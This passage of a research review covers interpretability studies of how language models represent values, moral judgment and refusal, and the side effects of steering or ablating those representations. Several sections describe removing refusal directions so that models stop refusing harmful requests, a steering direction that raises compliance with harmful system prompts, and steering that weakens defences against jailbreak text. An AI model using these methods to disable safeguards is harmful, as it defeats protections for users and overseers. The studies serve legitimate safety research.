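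Evidence from other models points to supervised fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training with 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each response supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic, and human checks of 100 responses agreed with it 92% of the time.

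Stances changed early in supervised fine-tuning, and how they changed depended on the examples. On immigration, training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its probability of a neutral response by 0.38, mostly in the first 9% of training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive response by 0.15. Neither collection was meant to teach political views, but the researchers estimated that 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

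Further training on two standard sets of preference pairs had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the pairs themselves, in which the better and worse responses differ mostly in style rather than in the values they express. They describe the remaining changes as minimal. That description fits the results for abortion better than those for climate action, where two of the three training methods raised support by 0.20 and 0.27.

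The researchers then built pairs of responses that took opposite sides. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) strengthened stances the model already favoured and moved it only partway toward those it didn't. Proximal policy optimisation changed support for immigration by at most 0.02, probably because it penalises departures from the fine-tuned model. Llama 3.1's neutral style may therefore come from neutral examples rather than human preferences. If Meta released versions saved between the training stages, Tam could test this by scoring them.

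### Values expressed by default and on instruction

Tam's post-trained model is neutral by default, but chat models can argue for one side when told to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, tested whether models use the same internal components to express values by default and when instructed to. They studied ten values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as benevolence, achievement and tradition.

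The researchers collected responses to 26,334 real user queries under two conditions, one with no system prompt and one with a prompt to prioritise a particular value. In each condition, an AI judge sorted the responses by whether they expressed the value. The researchers then used a difference of means to compute a default direction and an instructed direction for each value.

In Qwen2.5 7B, the two directions for the same value overlapped but weren't identical. To find out what the overlap does, the researchers removed from each direction the part that lies along the other, then steered with what remained. The table gives the average increase in the target value across ten values and five languages:

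| Direction added | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Written answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Instructed | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Default, without the overlap | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Instructed, without the overlap | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the instructed direction has a larger independent part than the other direction does. The questionnaire results clearly support this, but in written answers the independent parts of the two directions had almost the same effect. The instructed direction's advantage may therefore partly reflect how the model handles a questionnaire.

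The common component seems to represent the values themselves. Amplifying the neurons aligned with it often raised value scores more than amplifying neurons specific to either direction. The common directions for the ten values also roughly formed the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones far apart.

Steering with the default remainder produced more varied text, in which about 40% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 20% for the instructed remainder. The instructed remainder tended to produce stock words such as "excellence" and "goal". Neurons specific to the default direction for achievement responded to personal projects and setbacks, even where the text didn't mention achievement by name.

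The differences between the instructed and default directions were similar across all ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Adding this common difference made models follow other instructions more closely, including instructions about grammatical gender in translations and system prompts to answer harmful requests. It helped little with strict formatting rules that seemed beyond the models' ability. The common difference therefore appears to promote compliance in general. Researchers who look for a political direction by telling a model to play a socialist or a conservative may find a direction that partly reflects instruction-following.

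The default directions may partly represent the subjects of the questions. For example, responses that express achievement probably come more often from questions about work and ambition. Comparing several responses to the same question would remove this difference in subject.

None of these interventions removes a component. If the common component is necessary, removing it should weaken both the default value and the model's ability to express that value on request. Removing a model's default political stance could then also damage its ability to explain that stance.

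### Value neurons

Work on individual neurons suggests that a small part of a model can influence its values. In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of a person with a certain value or its opposite, and told them to answer everyday questions in line with the description. They grouped the values into four broad types: openness to change, concern for others, conservation and self-enhancement. For each neuron, they calculated δ, the share of prompts that activated it under the target value minus the share under the opposite. They counted a neuron as a value neuron if its δ was above 3% or below −3%.

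The neurons linked to values made up less than 0.4% of the 14,336 feed-forward neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and most were around layer 15 of 32. To strengthen a value, the researchers suppressed the neurons that were more active for its opposite and multiplied the activity of those more active for the value by 1 + 2δ, where δ is the difference in how often the neuron was active. A neuron active in 60% of prompts for a value and 50% for its opposite has a δ of 0.10, so its activity rises by a fifth. After these edits, an AI judge gave Llama's responses average scores of 4.08 to 4.68 out of 5 for the four types of value. Larger edits raised the scores further, and reversing the edits lowered them. Editing equal numbers of random neurons had little effect.

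The share of neurons is small partly because the researchers chose a 3% threshold as a compromise between strong effects and readable text. The comparison with random neurons may also be weak. Most random neurons have a δ near zero, and the formula would multiply the activity of a neuron with a δ of 1% by only 1.02. Su and colleagues say they edited the random neurons in the same way but don't say what values of δ they used. A stricter control would use random neurons that are as active as the selected ones and change them by the same amounts.

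Su and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the edited models' factual accuracy or reasoning. They found the value neurons by instructing models to adopt a value, so some of these neurons may belong to the compliance mechanism that Han and colleagues describe. Repeating the search without those instructions and comparing the two sets of neurons would show how many also contribute to the values a model expresses by default.

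## Moral judgment and its link to refusal

Many studies find "moral" parts of a model much as Su and colleagues found value neurons, by comparing the model's activity on moral text and on immoral or neutral text. Liga, Yu and Magnini point out in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) that parts found this way may not be specific to morality. The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" concerns a moral matter, calls for a verdict on someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A component that changes the next word from "wrong" to "justified" could be responding to any of the three. If it responds to verdicts in general, removing it will also change how the model judges rude remarks and risky shortcuts.

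### Heads that serve every kind of verdict

To separate these possibilities, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in only one to three tokens. Some pairs differ morally and others by a different norm:

| Norm | Situation | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | A child is crying at a playground | Comforting the child | Mocking the child |
| Prudence | A first camping trip is coming up | Inspecting the tent | Forgetting the tent |
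| Etiquette | A guest arrives at a party | Greeting the host | Avoiding the host |
| Aesthetics | Hedges grow outside a historic mansion | Trimming them | Hacking them |
| Evidence | Someone is about to cite a surprising statistic | Verifying it | Trusting it |

Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories. The researchers kept 227 pairs on which the annotators largely agreed: 80 moral ones, 107 about other norms, and 40 about how good a thing is, such as the taste of strawberries.

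The study used seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and a post-trained version. Each phrase ended in "is morally" or just "is", and the model predicted the next word. A phrase's score is the total probability of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative ones. The model's preference for the better version of an action is the difference between the two versions' scores. For example, if comforting the child scores 0.4 and mocking it scores −0.3, the preference is 0.7.

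An earlier search on 73 other moral pairs had picked out ten attention heads in each model. To measure a head's effect on a new pair, the researchers copied its output from the better version into the worse one and recorded how far the score moved. They then divided the size of this effect by the total for all heads, because nearly every head has a larger raw effect on moral pairs than on neutral ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, comparing raw effects would have classified 442 of the 512 heads as moral.

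The ten heads accounted for about the same share of the total on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms. Averaged over the 14 models, the ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals fall within 0.8 to 1.25, the range the researchers had chosen in advance to mean no meaningful difference between the two kinds of pairs. When they chose ten new heads using half of the new moral pairs, the ratios on the other half were 1.04 and 0.99.

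The heads aren't limited to norms either. In some extra pairs, something good or bad merely happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the word "morally" was left out, the heads' share on these pairs equalled their share on pairs about norms and was about a fifth higher than on pairs about things.

Even with equal shares, the heads could pass on different information each time, writing moral information along one direction and prudential information along another. Steering gives some evidence against a complete split, because adding a direction computed from the nonmoral norms alone made every model rate the moral phrases more favourably. Directions computed separately from moral and nonmoral pairs had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94. These are large overlaps, but a similarity of 0.72 is an angle of 44 degrees, so part of the moral direction could still be specific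 to morality.

### What removing the heads costs

Liga and colleagues also replaced the output of the ten heads with its average, which removes any information the heads carry about a particular phrase. In the median model, this reduced the preference on moral pairs by 23% with the word "morally" and 18% without it. On other norms, the reductions were 28% and 21%. Doing the same to ten random heads reduced the preference by about 1%.

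The effect was larger on text the researchers hadn't written. They tested 400 sentences from ETHICS, a public test of moral judgment, half describing acceptable acts ("I trained my enormous dog to shake hands with people") and half unacceptable ones. Ablating the ten heads reduced the difference in score between the two halves by 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads. So the models rely on these heads for ordinary moral sentences. ETHICS has no matching sentences about etiquette or prudence, so only the researchers' own pairs support the claim that the heads are general.

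These figures are medians, and results varied across models. On the ETHICS sentences, removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any of 20 random sets in 10 to 13 of the 14 models, depending on the prompt. When the models had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B", that was true of only six or seven, although the median loss on moral pairs was still 24%. Some of the heads' effect may therefore be specific to producing words like "good" and "wrong". Researchers usually measure political stances with forced choices, so a component that changes the adjectives in an essay on the minimum wage might have little effect on a model's questionnaire answers.

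### The small part that is specific to morality

The models can distinguish moral matters from others. Given five example sentences and then asked to complete "[phrase] is a matter of", they favoured the annotators' category 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

To test whether this knowledge affects verdicts, Liga and colleagues used a method that estimates which words the model is about to produce, based on the hidden state at one layer. The method gives a direction for moral words such as "ethics". In the eight models of up to 3 billion parameters, they removed this direction or replaced it with the direction for another norm. In seven of these models, the preference on moral pairs fell by 2% to 11%, while the preference on other pairs fell less or not at all. Since the direction comes from words rather than the test pairs, the researchers can't have accidentally tuned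 it to the pairs.

A few per cent could be an underestimate, though, because the intervention changed only the final token at one layer. Later layers could have restored the moral category, or other copies of it could have survived, as in Jiang's experiments. Removing the category at every layer and checking whether a new probe can still detect it would give a more reliable estimate.

Removing neurons chosen for responding differently to moral pairs had similarly small effects. It lowered the moral preference by 5% to 9% in four Llama models, and only when the prompt lacked the word "morally". Even this effect may have more to do with the situation described than with morality. The researchers wrote 23 sets of phrases in which the same harm falls either on someone else or on the person acting, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. Removing the neurons weakened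 both judgments about equally. The two cases could still be distinguished from the hidden states, where a classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral version 90% of the time.

Sparse-autoencoder features performed worst. Most of the features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones responded to the word "morally". They were nearly as active on "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as on a real moral question. In Llama 3.2 1B, their average activity on moral prompts fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the last word was changed to "typically". Similarly, a search for political features could find ones that respond only to the word "conservative" if every prompt in one group contained it. The autoencoders also captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so better ones might still find features for moral content.

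### When moral and other kinds of good interfere

If a model uses a general evaluation mechanism to judge morality, its moral judgments might affect unrelated ones. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) reported this effect in *Value Entanglement*. They wrote sentences about 17 acts, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but the correlation in Qwen2.5 7B was 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to +10, the model gave 9.29 to a correct sentence about paying for clean water and −3.77 to an equally correct one about abandoning one's children.

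Immoral content lowered ratings of grammar and of the price of objects mentioned in passing, but bad grammar hardly affected the moral ratings. Several other open-weight models had the same problem. The large commercial models kept their ratings of morality and grammar separate, though some smaller commercial models mixed morality with price.

Cho and colleagues then computed a morality direction from good and bad acts and ablated it at strength 2, which reverses the component along that direction. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68. The model's grammar ratings became more accurate, and the correlation between rated and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of animal sizes and other unrelated properties showed no consistent change.

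The researchers describe this as removing moral information that had interfered with the other ratings. But removal at strength 1 had no reliable effect, and it isn't obvious why reversing the component should work better. Several directions may carry the moral signal. Suppose a grammar rating is *g* + *m*<sub>1</sub> + *m*<sub>2</sub>, where *g* is real grammatical quality and both *m* terms equal the moral value *m*. Removing one leaves *g* + *m*, which is still biased. Reversing one gives *g* − *m* + *m* = *g*, which is correct because the reversed term cancels the other. Removing several moral directions at strength 1 would test this explanation.

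### Directions for moral foundations

Another line of research draws on moral foundations theory, from social psychology, which holds that people's moral judgments rest on several concerns, usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each concern in seven base models and their post-trained versions. The models have 7 to 70 billion parameters, making them larger than most in this field. Each direction is a difference of means from about 200 short scenarios per concern, with breaches of social convention as a control.

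The researchers tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all 35 combinations of base model and concern, posts about the concern scored higher on average than the comparison posts. The separation was modest, at 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. In the weakest cases, a relevant post outscored a comparison post only about 55% of the time. These figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best, so they somewhat overstate the separation.

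Post-training increased the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B. The decreases are harder to trust than the increases because the comparison used the layer where the base model's separation was highest, and a value chosen for being the highest tends to drop when anything changes.

When Yu and colleagues steered models along the moral directions, answers to a standard questionnaire about moral concerns shifted almost in proportion to the steering strength in 68 of 70 cases. Adding ten sparse-autoencoder features per concern usually worked at least as well. Steering along the moral directions also shifted answers to a question about political ideology, in a pattern that matches the known link between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity. This result comes from one question, but it suggests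 that some of what looks like a partisan direction could be moral content, or that some of what looks like moral content could be partisan.

These steering experiments test whether the directions can change the models' answers, not whether the models need them. The 68 successes also cover only the concern that each direction represents, so they can't by themselves rule out that steering made the model agree more with moral statements of every kind. Liga and colleagues' general evaluative direction would lead us to expect that broader effect.

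Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for such a common component by training probes for six foundations (the sixth is liberty) in open models from the research institute Ai2. At each layer of OLMo-2 1B, the foundations' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.22 to 0.27, compared with 0.013 for a set of nonmoral concepts such as tense and topic. The foundations' directions therefore overlap but remain distinct. The overlap could represent morality or the emotional charge of moral sentences, since the comparison set didn't include matched emotional concepts.

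The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty should form one cluster and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The probes showed no sign of this, and the closest pairs often had one foundation from each group. But six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would give a *p*-value of 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The study also trained probes to distinguish 15 kinds of moral dilemma from neutral sentences. One kind sets care against authority, as when a nurse breaks the rules to ease a patient's pain. The directions for the two foundations in conflict explained at most about 12% of the dilemma direction's squared length, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. Most of what distinguishes a dilemma from a neutral sentence therefore lies outside the foundation directions, so removing the direction for care might do little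 to change a model's advice on a real conflict.

### An ablation without controls

Reblitz-Richardson removed moral foundation directions from OLMo-2 7B and tested the effect on 48 prompts. Removing a foundation's direction harmed the model's continuations about that foundation more than those about the others, and the gap grew from −0.12 at layer 4 to −0.32 at layer 14. Adding a direction had the opposite effect, and the gap rose from 0.08 at the lowest strength to 3.59 at the highest, which was 20 times as strong. Reblitz-Richardson calls these checks "preliminary, uncontrolled" because they included no comparison with random directions.

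Comparing foundations controls for general damage to the model, which should affect all six about equally. It doesn't exclude the possibility that each direction reflects the subject matter of its prompts. Text about care probably mentions children, illness and pain more often than text about loyalty does. Hidden states for such text would have a larger component along the care direction, so ablating that direction would change them more, whether or not the model uses it for anything moral.

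Removing random directions wouldn't settle this, because hidden states have only small components along them. A better control would be a direction for the subject without the moral content, computed, for instance, from neutral sentences about hospitals and neutral sentences about sports teams. If removing it harmed continuations about care just as much, we could conclude little about morality from the result. The paper also acknowledges that the strongest steering pushes hidden states well outside their normal range.

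### Moral knowledge before and after post-training

Most of these studies trace moral representations to pretraining. Liga and colleagues found that the heads' relative importance was similar in base and post-trained models, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Cho and colleagues found the overlap between moral, grammatical and economic value in base models too. Neither study followed a model during training.

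In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson tracked the moral representation in OLMo-3 7B across training, using the intermediate versions that Ai2 releases. The study defined a moral subspace as all linear combinations of three directions, each of which separates moral from neutral text in a different source: short stories about everyday conduct, fables, and the ETHICS dataset. After 1,000 training steps, the representation already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with its form at the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it about 40 degrees from that pretrained form, to a similarity of 0.757. Preference training and reinforcement learning hardly changed it further.

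The post-trained model's refusal direction, by contrast, only slightly resembles its precursor in the base model. Reblitz-Richardson computed both directions from the same harmful and harmless requests and found a cosine similarity of 0.155. This is small but above chance, since 95% of comparison directions stayed below 0.070. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over the last 13 pretraining checkpoints, so the base model wasn't gradually developing the later refusal direction.

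The paper compares this 0.155 with 0.999 for the moral subspace, but 0.999 comes from comparing the end of pretraining with itself or something very close to it. The like-for-like figure is 0.757, which also spans post-training and is still much higher than 0.155.

Some of it could come from where the study took its measurements. It measured moral content at the words of a text, but refusal at the marker just before the model's answer. A base model has probably seen few such markers, so its hidden state there may differ for reasons unrelated to refusal. Measuring the refusal precursor at the last word of the request too would help test this. Probes scored 100% at every stage, but it is hard to conclude from this that post-training left moral knowledge intact, because scores that are perfect from the start can't show whether the knowledge later improved or got worse.

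Hidden states also vary less along the finished refusal direction than along at least nine in ten comparison directions. This may partly explain why removing refusal does so little other damage, because on most text there is hardly anything along that direction to remove.

### What refusal takes from moral knowledge

Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harm and refusal along different directions. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports the same in a multilingual model. In the model's middle layers, the directions for harm in English and in several Indian languages were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of about 0.90. The change in the hidden state that accompanies refusal was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer and became much larger in the late layers. This would explain how a model can recognise harm equally well in every language and still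 refuse more often in some.

Perpendicular directions can still influence each other through later layers, so researchers can only find out what refusal depends on by changing the input to that decision.

Reblitz-Richardson did this in OLMo-3 with 42 pairs of similar requests. One asks for help planning to embezzle from an employer, for example, and its partner for help managing the employer's money honestly. Copying hidden-state content from one request into the other shifts the model's score along the refusal direction. The study then copied only the part that lies within *k* moral directions and computed

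*R*(*k*) = shift from copying *k* moral directions / shift from copying everything.

It did the same for a direction that separates approving from disapproving judgments.

| Moral directions copied | *R* for refusal | *R* for moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

As the copied part grows, the effect on judgment keeps increasing, but the effect on refusal levels off at about a quarter. Copying a single direction for harm had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, at least as much as copying all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal depends on the harmfulness of a request and only slightly on the model's wider moral knowledge. Copying the moral subspace with harm removed still shifted refusal by about half as much, but the shift was too small to measure reliably.

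The evidence supports the negative half of the conclusion better than the positive half. If the harm direction accounts for a third of the effect on the refusal score, most of the effect comes from something else. About 76% of it came from outside the 16 moral directions, and the harm direction, which lies mostly outside them, explains only part of that. The rest could come from the topic, the wording or phrases such as "without getting caught". If so, the model's refusals depend even less on moral knowledge than the paper suggests.

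The difference between the two columns is also less certain than it looks. In the study's direct test, refusal and judgment differed by 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. The paper estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to settle whether they differ. Instead, the paper relies on the shape of the refusal curve, which levelled off in both the original 23 pairs and the 19 added later. But the 19 added pairs were inconclusive by themselves, and the set of pairs used for judgment was not expanded.

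These are also internal scores, not refusals. OLMo-3 rarely refuses the kind of request the study used to vary harmful intent. Even at the most severe level, it refused about one in six.

Removing the judgment direction at one layer of OLMo-3 raised its refusals of harmful requests from 62 to 74 out of 100, while removing random directions did not change any refusals. Judgment may therefore feed into refusal, perhaps by making the model more willing to approve of a borderline request. Alternatively, the judgment direction may overlap slightly with the model's mechanism for refusal. Checking whether the 12 newly refused requests were borderline before the ablation would help to decide between these explanations.

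### Whether other models do the same

The full copying test covers only OLMo-3, but shorter versions suggest that models differ. At layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment. Harm alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal, so Llama's refusals seem to draw on moral content more broadly. At layer 12 of OLMo-3, moral directions reproduced 43% of the effect on refusal and 53% of the effect on judgment. This gap is much smaller than in the main experiment, so the difference between refusal and judgment depends partly on the layer.

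Qwen2.5 7B fell in between, with moral directions reproducing 54% of the effect on refusal and harm alone reproducing 38%. However, 19 pairs were too few to tell whether refusal used less moral content than judgment did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the evidence is only correlational. While the model was reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace.

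Refusal also appears to be determined at an earlier layer in Llama than in OLMo-3. In Llama, removing harmful content from the hidden state lowered the refusal score at layers 8 to 14 but made almost no difference at layer 16. In OLMo-3, it still affected the score at layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that models that draw on more moral content may also determine refusal earlier, but presents this as a hypothesis because the models also differ in developer, training data and design.

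### Removing refusal and testing moral judgment

If refusal barely uses moral knowledge, a model without its refusal direction should judge moral questions as well as before. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by editing the weights of three models and giving them 48 moral questions with fixed answer options:

| Model | Refusals of harmful requests, before and after | Accuracy on moral questions, before and after |
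|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 57.5% → 0% | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% → 0% | 0.875 → 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% → 47.5% | 0.75 → 0.60 |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for OLMo-3's accuracy after the edit. The main text reports a slight fall from 0.75 to 0.73, while an appendix reports the rise from 0.75 to 0.79 shown here. On 48 questions, that means the model answered 36 correctly before the edit and either 35 or 38 after it, so both versions support the conclusion that little changed. A third set of figures, from 120 questions, shows accuracy going from 0.74 to 0.75, but these come from removing the direction at a single layer. That edit changed half of the model's decisions, 33 of them toward refusal and 17 away from it. OLMo-3 still refused after it, so these figures can't show what happens to moral judgment once refusal is gone.

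Removing the refusal direction made Qwen lose three correct answers on moral judgment, within the range that random edits produced. Llama lost seven, a small number, but random edits of the same size left its accuracy at about 0.75. Removing only half of the direction's component made Llama lose four correct answers, while it still refused 90% of harmful requests. Its moral judgment therefore got worse before its refusals declined, so the loss isn't a by-product of the model becoming more compliant.

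Reblitz-Richardson uses the copying test to explain the exception, arguing that Llama's refusal draws on broad moral content, so its refusal direction carries some of that content and the edit removes it along with refusal. This fits the evidence, but a poorly chosen direction might also explain the exception. The direction removed only about half of Llama's refusals, although Arditi and colleagues found directions that worked far better in the Llama models they tested. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that a more carefully chosen refusal direction does less damage to other abilities. If such a direction eliminated Llama's refusals and left its moral accuracy at 0.75, the apparent link between refusal and morality would be an effect of the method.

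Accuracy alone also doesn't show what kind of mistakes Llama made. Adding the refusal direction produced "No" answers in Zhao and colleagues' test, so a model with that direction removed might call more acts acceptable and still distinguish better acts from worse ones. If most of the seven lost answers changed from "wrong" to "acceptable", the edit would have shifted Llama's threshold for calling an act wrong and left its moral knowledge largely in place. Scoring opposing versions of each question, as Ko did for Taiwan, would distinguish a shifted threshold from a loss of moral knowledge.

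## Side effects on knowledge and on other values

Reblitz-Richardson edited Llama to stop it refusing, and the model also lost seven correct answers on moral questions. Side effects like this are the main evidence for entanglement. Researchers look for them by changing the targeted value or behavior, then retesting factual knowledge, general ability and the model's stances on unrelated subjects. Most of these studies steer models instead of ablating a direction, so they can't show directly what removing a value would change.

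### What researchers retest

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé divide the retesting into three parts. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities remain intact. Control specificity means that closely related behaviour does too, and robust specificity means that this related behaviour also remains intact on unfamiliar prompts. If researchers have reduced a model's lean on the minimum wage, for example, they might test its mathematics, then its ability to explain both sides of the issue, then the same ability in other languages.

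Steering can make a model less safe against attempts to defeat its safeguards even when it largely preserves general knowledge and safety on plainly harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé used five methods to steer chat models toward answering harmless requests that they wrongly refused. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama, general knowledge changed by between −8 and +3 percentage points, and safety on plainly harmful requests by between −10 and +1. When harmful requests were preceded by text designed to defeat the model's safeguards, safety fell by 19 to 30 points from 55%.

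Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, reduce side effects to one number. If *y<sub>d</sub>* is a model's score on test *d* before steering, *y*′<sub>*d*</sub> its score afterward and *n* the number of tests outside the target, then

entanglement = √[(1/*n*) Σ (*y*′<sub>*d*</sub> − *y<sub>d</sub>*)²].

Suppose an ablation changes the scores on three tests by +6, −6 and 0 points. The average change is zero, but entanglement, the root mean square of the changes, is 4.9. Squaring keeps opposite changes from cancelling out, but it also counts random fluctuation as entanglement, so a small value is hard to interpret without a repeat run of the unedited model to show how much scores vary by chance.

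Siu and colleagues steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on harmfulness, hallucination and social bias, and measured the effects on 17 datasets. Reasoning changed little, with entanglement, the measure of side effects, below 2% in every case. The largest changes were in social behaviours such as flattery, and in normative judgment, which covers everyday morality and political views. Steering against answers that contradict a supplied text shifted Gemma 2 2B politically to the left and Llama 3.1 8B to the right, so a political side effect in one model does not reliably predict the effect in another. Some of the side effects also came from poorly chosen steering directions. When the researchers dropped a check that rejects directions that disturb replies to ordinary prompts, entanglement rose sharply in most cases and often more than doubled.

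### Overlap, shared use and damage

Steering or ablating the direction for one value also changes the score for another value if the two directions are not perpendicular. Let *v* and *w* be unit vectors for the target value and the other value. Steering by an amount *b* along *v* changes the score along *w* by *b*(*v* · *w*), and ablating *v* from a hidden state *h* changes it by −(*h* · *v*)(*v* · *w*). For example, if *h* scores 3.6 along *v* and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, ablation lowers the score along *w* by 1.8. The side effect of ablation is largest on text that scores far from zero along *v*.

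Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, tested 32 scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. They pushed a word's hidden state along one scale and asked the model to rate the word on the others. The ratings shifted roughly in proportion to the cosine similarity between the scales. These side effects were much smaller in a 70-billion-parameter Llama than in a 3-billion-parameter one, but so were the intended effects, which suggests that the larger model is harder to steer in general. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports the same relationship in Gemma 3, where side effects between the most closely aligned pairs of scales averaged 10 percentage points in the smallest model.

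Overlap between directions predicts much less about whole replies. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models along directions for about 50 behaviours and scored the replies on 67. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007, so general disturbance can't explain these effects. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation, and the best other similarity measure explained 23%.

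One reason is that similarity is the same in both directions, but side effects often aren't. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were reliable, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this.

Later layers can produce such asymmetry because they transform the vector *v* that researchers add. Ong and colleagues estimated this transformation as a matrix *W*, using only unsteered text, and predicted the side effect as (*Wv*) · *r*, where *r* is a probe for the other behaviour a few layers later. For the 10% of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

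Two behaviours can also stay linked after researchers remove the overlap between their directions. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on invented documents about a character called Ducky, who explains science like a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Training on the documents alone changed neither behaviour. When the researchers then steered the model toward the duck style, it discouraged friendships in up to 70% of replies across the layers and steering strengths tested. The maximum was still 60% after they subtracted the part of the steering direction that overlapped with the direction for discouraging friendships. The same steering had no such effect on a model that hadn't trained on the documents, so some later part of the trained model must connect the two behaviours.

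A third possibility is that the intervention was too strong and simply damaged the model. The signs of this are a drop in general ability and similar effects from a random direction of the same size or from a push in the opposite direction. Damage could still explain why Qwen3-8B replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, and why the model produced the invented quotations that Tam found under partisan steering.

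### Political features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) is an early quantitative test of such side effects, and one of the few on a commercial model. The researchers steered 29 sparse-autoencoder features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, scores on general-knowledge and biomedical questions changed little between −5 and 5 but dropped sharply outside that range, in some cases until the model was unusable.

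Moving the pro-life feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and moving a feature for left-wing ideology over the same range lowered it by 47. The pro-life feature also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, although it didn't appear to be active on text about immigration. The immigration feature changed that share by only 3.9 points.

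General ability stayed intact, so damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The immigration feature responds to the narrow idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers, and the questions may have had little to do with jobs, which makes the comparison between the two features less surprising. This doesn't explain the pro-life feature's effect on immigration, but that effect is consistent with the neurons Zhang and colleagues found in smaller models, which encode a stance across many topics.

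Instructions in plain language produce similar links. Durmus et al. (2024), in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, told the model to hold a view on abortion and then asked about both subjects:

| View on abortion in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13% | 41% |
| Generally for | 13% | 16% |
| Mixed | 47% | 34% |
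| Generally against | 83% | 51% |
| Strongly against | 68% | 48% |

In most cases, a model told to oppose abortion also gave more anti-immigration answers, as an American reader might expect. The first row is an exception, since strong support for abortion rights went with more anti-immigration answers than mild support. Using only ten samples per question adds noise, but a gap of 25 points suggests that a prompt doesn't simply shift answers left or right on a single political scale.

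Anthropic also found features that seemed to reduce bias in general. Turning up features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives lowered bias scores on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. Only the neutrality feature reduced accuracy on that test, and only slightly. A separate feature for political neutrality raised anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic treats as the neutral value, but choosing at random between two answers would also give 50%. The model's knowledge scores stayed intact, so it could still choose sensibly where a right answer existed, but it may have chosen at random on matters of opinion.

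### Emotions and German voter advice

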